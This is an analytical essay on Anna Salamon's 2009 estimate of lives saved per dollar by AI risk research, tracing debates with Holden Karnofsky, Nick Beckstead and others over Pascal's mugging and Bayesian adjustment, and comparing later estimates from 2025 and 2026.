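In June 2010, Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, first responded on GiveWell's blog to readers who had asked about the Singularity Institute. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend that year's Summit and said he might change his mind in either direction.

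The main argument took place in the comments, where a reader asked whether any charity for people alive today could match even a small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky granted the point if taken literally, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the claim that existential-risk charities are the best ones to support. He had heard no proposal that convinced him it would improve humanity's chances more than everyday good works, which do so by adding to the world's resources and skills. It also bothered him that the arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out. This last objection applies in part to Salamon's calculation, because none of her four probabilities depends on who does the research.

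Karnofsky also worried about falling for Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number is large enough, paying has the higher expected value in a naive calculation.

### Beckstead's reply

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher involved with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away a tenth of their income, replied that a small probability doesn't make something a Pascal's mugging. In some swing states, one voter has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, but people don't consider voting there a mugging. Reducing existential risk is also a collective effort, in which one person rarely makes the difference but the group may do well on average.

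Beckstead calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives among people who already exist, which he thought more important than a good election result. He argued that paying for a one in 10 million chance of that cut, which lowers the risk by only one in a billion, would therefore be no more of a mugging than voting. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect, since millions of other people vote and few work on existential risk. But he believed that a lifetime of effective donations could lower the risk by one in a billion.

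That is about seven expected lives, slightly fewer than Salamon's figure implies for a single dollar. If a lifetime's donations come to $100,000, she was claiming over 100,000 times as many lives per dollar as Beckstead was. He meant his number as a minimum, but at that minimum each life costs about $14,000, while GiveWell's estimate for VillageReach was under $1,000. A donor who cared only about people alive today could accept Beckstead's whole argument and still give to VillageReach. Beckstead acknowledged that other things might have a higher expected return.

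Karnofsky answered that low probabilities alone didn't trouble him. He would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. By a mugging he meant a case where he had no sense of the probability, except that it seemed very low. Beckstead replied that people can be sure of a lower bound on a probability without having an estimate of it. He didn't know how likely the copper market was to boom in 30 years, but he would put the chance at one in a thousand or more and bet accordingly. Karnofsky wouldn't accept even a very small lower bound on the institute's chance of success, but he added that anyone confident that the chance was above 0.01 per cent should reach a different conclusion.

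Setting no lower bound at all on such probabilities is hard to defend. *Stop Adding Zeroes*, a 2015 Slate Star Codex post, considers a critic's suggestion that a $1,000 donation might cut the risk from AI by only 10⁻⁶⁶. The post multiplies the chances that a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all hit the same researcher, that Trump and Sanders tie for the presidency, and that the researcher wins the lottery twice running. The product is about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the critic's figure.

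A chance of 0.01 per cent is much harder to establish, but it would be enough, because at the $62 million implied by Salamon's figures, a 0.01 per cent chance of saving 7 billion people costs about $90 a life. Her figure was 7 per cent, so she wasn't relying on a tiny probability. The institute wasn't either. Its staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that others might invoke Pascal's mugging on its behalf "but we don't". The better objection to her 7 per cent is that nobody knew how far off it might be.

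### Shrinking the estimate

Karnofsky developed that objection in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five. BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking site, accounts for this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88.

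Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out an equivalent for charities, which have no reviews to count. Suppose that before seeing any estimate, your beliefs about a charity's value follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of σp. You then see an estimate X, whose error is also normal, with a standard deviation of σe. Your best guess should now be:

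X × σp² ÷ (σp² + σe²)

You can take the estimate almost literally when its error is small compared with the spread of the prior, but you should almost ignore it when the error is large. Karnofsky applied this to the mugger by setting σp at 1 and making the error as large as the estimate itself, so that the true value could easily be zero or 2X. The best guess is then X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X. Once X is above 1, a bigger threat deserves less weight, so the mugger gains nothing by inventing more victims.

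To apply the formula to Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar, suppose that σp is 0.001 lives per dollar. A charity that saves a life for $1,000 is then one standard deviation above zero.

| Error in the estimate (lives per dollar) | Best guess (lives per dollar) | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | $0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.0000125 | $80,000 |
| 8 | 0.000000125 | $8 million |

The second row assumes an error of only 10 per cent, far smaller than anyone could expect from Salamon's guesses, yet the research no longer looks like a bargain. By this standard, her tenfold allowance for a soft takeoff is much too small. Karnofsky objected to such ad hoc discounts because their size isn't tied to how weak the estimate is or how strong the prior is.

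But these results come mostly from the shape of the prior. Eight lives per dollar is 8,000 standard deviations from the centre, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. Shulman agreed that people should combine a prior with the evidence, but wrote that historical data had "devastatingly falsified" a normal prior for charities. His example was a donor a century ago who, with such a prior, would have refused to believe that eradicating smallpox could do as much good as it did. Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, also accepted the adjustment in principle but rejected the normal distribution for cases like the mugger's.

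Karnofsky replied that most of his argument didn't depend on a normal distribution, and that a log-normal one would also fit. In a log-normal prior, the bell curve describes orders of magnitude, so some charities can be thousands of times better than others. David Barry, a commenter on the essay, guessed at a log-normal prior for GiveWell's view of charities that treat schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Its median was $4,500 per life saved, and one standard deviation was a factor of ten.

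With Barry's prior, the same method adjusts Salamon's 12.5 cents a life to a median of about $24 if her estimate has a standard error of a factor of ten, and about $1,600 if the error is a factor of 1,000. The second figure equals GiveWell's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation. The expected number of lives per dollar is higher than these medians suggest, because a log-normal distribution has a long tail of very good outcomes. A donor with Barry's prior could discount Salamon's estimate heavily and still find the cause promising, while a donor with the normal prior would dismiss the cause even if her estimate were nearly right.

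*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long 2013 reply, challenged the essay's whole approach. Karnofsky answered that he had always agreed with the title. In his view, the possibility of a vast gain neither rules out a charity nor shows that it is good.

Amodei doubted that anyone should use his formula for real calculations, because so many of its inputs are impossible to quantify. He compared explicit expected-value estimates to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but useless in practice. GiveWell continued to use explicit estimates. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes adjusting key inputs sceptically, whereas Karnofsky's essay had adjusted the final answer. Someone could adjust the inputs to Salamon's estimate in the same way, starting with the 30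 per cent chance that current work makes the difference.

### The 2012 essay

In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the institute. He had three main objections to its plans. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent even if the institute built an AI that it and a hundred expert reviewers believed to be safe, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He also thought the institute ignored the difference between an agent, which acts on its conclusions, and a tool like Google Maps, which only displays them. Finally, he thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the institute's idea of a "Friendly" AI would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

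The two 90 per cent doubts raise Salamon's estimate of the cost of saving a life to only $5. They cut her 40 per cent chance of safeguards to 10 per cent, and her 30 per cent chance that current work matters to 3 per cent, which divides the estimated benefit by 40. The objection about tools is more serious because it could mean the work does harm. Karnofsky thought that tools were much safer than agents and that the institute was encouraging people to build agents, so if its work had any effect, it would raise the risk of extinction.

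He also doubted the organisation itself, citing the 2009 theft, a lack of impressive achievements and few expert endorsements. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it. Muehlhauser, who had become executive director the previous November, accepted many of the complaints about competence. He wrote that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, and that much of what he had since fixed was covered in *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

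Neither the 2011 essay nor the 2012 one mentions Salamon's talk or her estimate of eight lives per dollar. The 2012 essay names her only as Muehlhauser's co-author on a paper from that year. The 2011 essay takes its examples of estimates used too literally from Giving What We Can and a website of rough calculations about philanthropy. It also criticises people who favour extinction charities at "any imaginable probability of success", which was not Salamon's argument. Karnofsky's objections apply to her estimate, but there is no sign that he had it in mind.

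### How much the talk influenced people

The best evidence that the talk reached donors is on LessWrong, in Salamon's answer to the SENS donor and Wildeford's response to the 2011 fundraiser. In another discussion there, someone recalled that Salamon had calculated eight lives per dollar, "no doubt impressively caveated and with error bars aplenty". People evidently remembered the number better than the reasoning, since the person who replied couldn't recall whether Salamon meant donations to the institute or to existential risk work in general.

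In the same discussion, someone at the institute was unsure whether donating to it reduced existential risk more than supporting Giving What We Can, because so many Giving What We Can members already cared about the subject. A member confirmed this and thought most of the directors were interested too. But Giving What We Can recommended no existential-risk charities, because it wanted reliable data and a robust estimate looked very hard to make. These members were interested in existential risk without relying on a figure like Salamon's, and nobody in the exchange credited her talk with persuading them.

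The talk doesn't seem to have won over the large donors either. Thiel was already involved before it, and he gave the institute $250,000 in the year before its February 2011 interview with GiveWell. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became a donor after he spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone who could refute the institute's ideas and found nobody. In Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), a written exchange, Tallinn valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread those ideas, which is at best indirect credit for a talk given there. The institute's income also didn't obviously jump. It took in $631,794 in 2009 and roughly $500,000 to $700,000 in the year before the interview, although its chief operating officer expected the final 2010 total to exceed 2009's.

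Effective altruists had other routes to the same concern. When Beckstead debated Karnofsky in 2010, he used a very similar calculation but cited the philosopher Derek Parfit on collective action. His 2013 doctoral thesis argued that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important. Bostrom's influence is easier to trace. By 2015, critics were using his calculations as examples of extravagance. *Stop Adding Zeroes* responds to a journalist's attack on effective altruism's interest in AI, and the numbers in dispute are Bostrom's estimates of up to 10⁵⁴ future years of life.

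Karnofsky's path shows that support for AI risk research depended little on any one estimate. In 2012, he rejected the institute but called existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. In a *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he said that half of GiveWell's preliminary investigations now concerned global catastrophic risks, which include disasters that would leave survivors. Yudkowsky objected that this grouped dangers with very different chances of ending humanity's future. Open Philanthropy, the funder that grew out of GiveWell's research into new causes, later made large grants for AI safety, with far more money than the institute had in 2009.

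Amodei's views changed too. In the comments on the 2011 essay, he wrote that the existential risks he took seriously were "mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war". Ten years later he was running an AI company founded largely out of concern about safety. Salamon's talk was an early attempt to estimate the value of AI risk research, and it gave some LessWrong readers a memorable reason to donate, but the surviving evidence doesn't show that it had a larger influence.

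### Estimates in 2025 and 2026

People still make calculations like Salamon's, now with more elaborate models. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks this question for the United States. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. Like Salamon, Jones counts only people now alive in his main calculation.

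Jones's baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction from AI, occurring after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly varied inputs. The average optimum was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

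The baseline answer looks too high given its inputs. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 a person at $10 million a life. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero. The March 2025 draft appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year of lost consumption. Correcting this would also make zero the best amount in more of the simulations.

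Jones assumes that money reduces the risk far less than Salamon did. She assumed that about $62 million would cut it by 7.7 percentage points. In his baseline, spending a year's American GDP, about $29 trillion, cuts it by a quarter of a point. Even counting lives saved worldwide, each life costs about $1.4 million, more than 10 million times her figure. Neither had data on how well such spending works.

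A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania faced the same gap in 2026, when he posted a calculator on the Effective Altruism Forum to help him choose a career. He started with a 0.75 per cent chance of catastrophe and assumed that each doubling of research effort would cut that chance by 5 per cent of its current level. He also assumed that he would join a field of about 1,100 people, that he would have only 3.6 working years before AI made his career irrelevant, and that there was a 30 per cent chance his work would add something a replacement's wouldn't. He estimated that about 90 billion lives were at stake, including future generations. On these figures, he would have to donate about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities to do as much good as his work would.

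That is far lower than the 2009 estimate, though it still sounds extravagant. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the student's figures come to fewer than 200 lives for each year of research by an average member of the field. Salamon's 800 lives for half a day come to 400,000 a year. The student was least confident about the 5 per cent, because nobody had measured it. Commenters pointed out that he had left out the chance of doing harm. One believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development.

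The table compares Salamon's other inputs with recent figures. The 2026 survey covers 59 leaders and thinkers who attended a meeting on existential risk, and the 2023 figures come from a forecasting tournament.

| | Salamon, 2009 | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of powerful AI | 80% at some point | 50% by 2033 (median answer, 2026 survey) |
| Chance of catastrophe from AI | 38%, or 46% without current work | 25% by 2100 (median, 2026 survey); 3% (experts) and 0.38% (superforecasters) by 2100, 2023 tournament |
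| People alive | 7 billion | 8 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell's best charities | under $1,000 | $3,000 to $5,500 |

The survey's 25 per cent also includes humanity permanently losing control of its future, and people who attend such a meeting are more worried than most. Even their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, so Salamon's estimate of the danger is still within the range of informed opinion, though towards the high end.

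Two of the changes help her case. If powerful AI arrives in the 2030s, most people alive today will live to see it, so counting the present population makes more sense than it did without a date. The rising cost of saving a life elsewhere also makes AI safety easier to justify. At $1,000 a life and 7 billion people, a dollar had to lower the chance of extinction by one in 7 trillion to match GiveWell's best charity. At $4,000 a life and 8 billion people, it has to lower the chance by only one in 32 trillion.

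But the field's main shortage is now talent rather than money, as the people at the 2026 meeting broadly agreed. Salamon's rate of $100 for half a day is probably far too low for a skilled researcher today.
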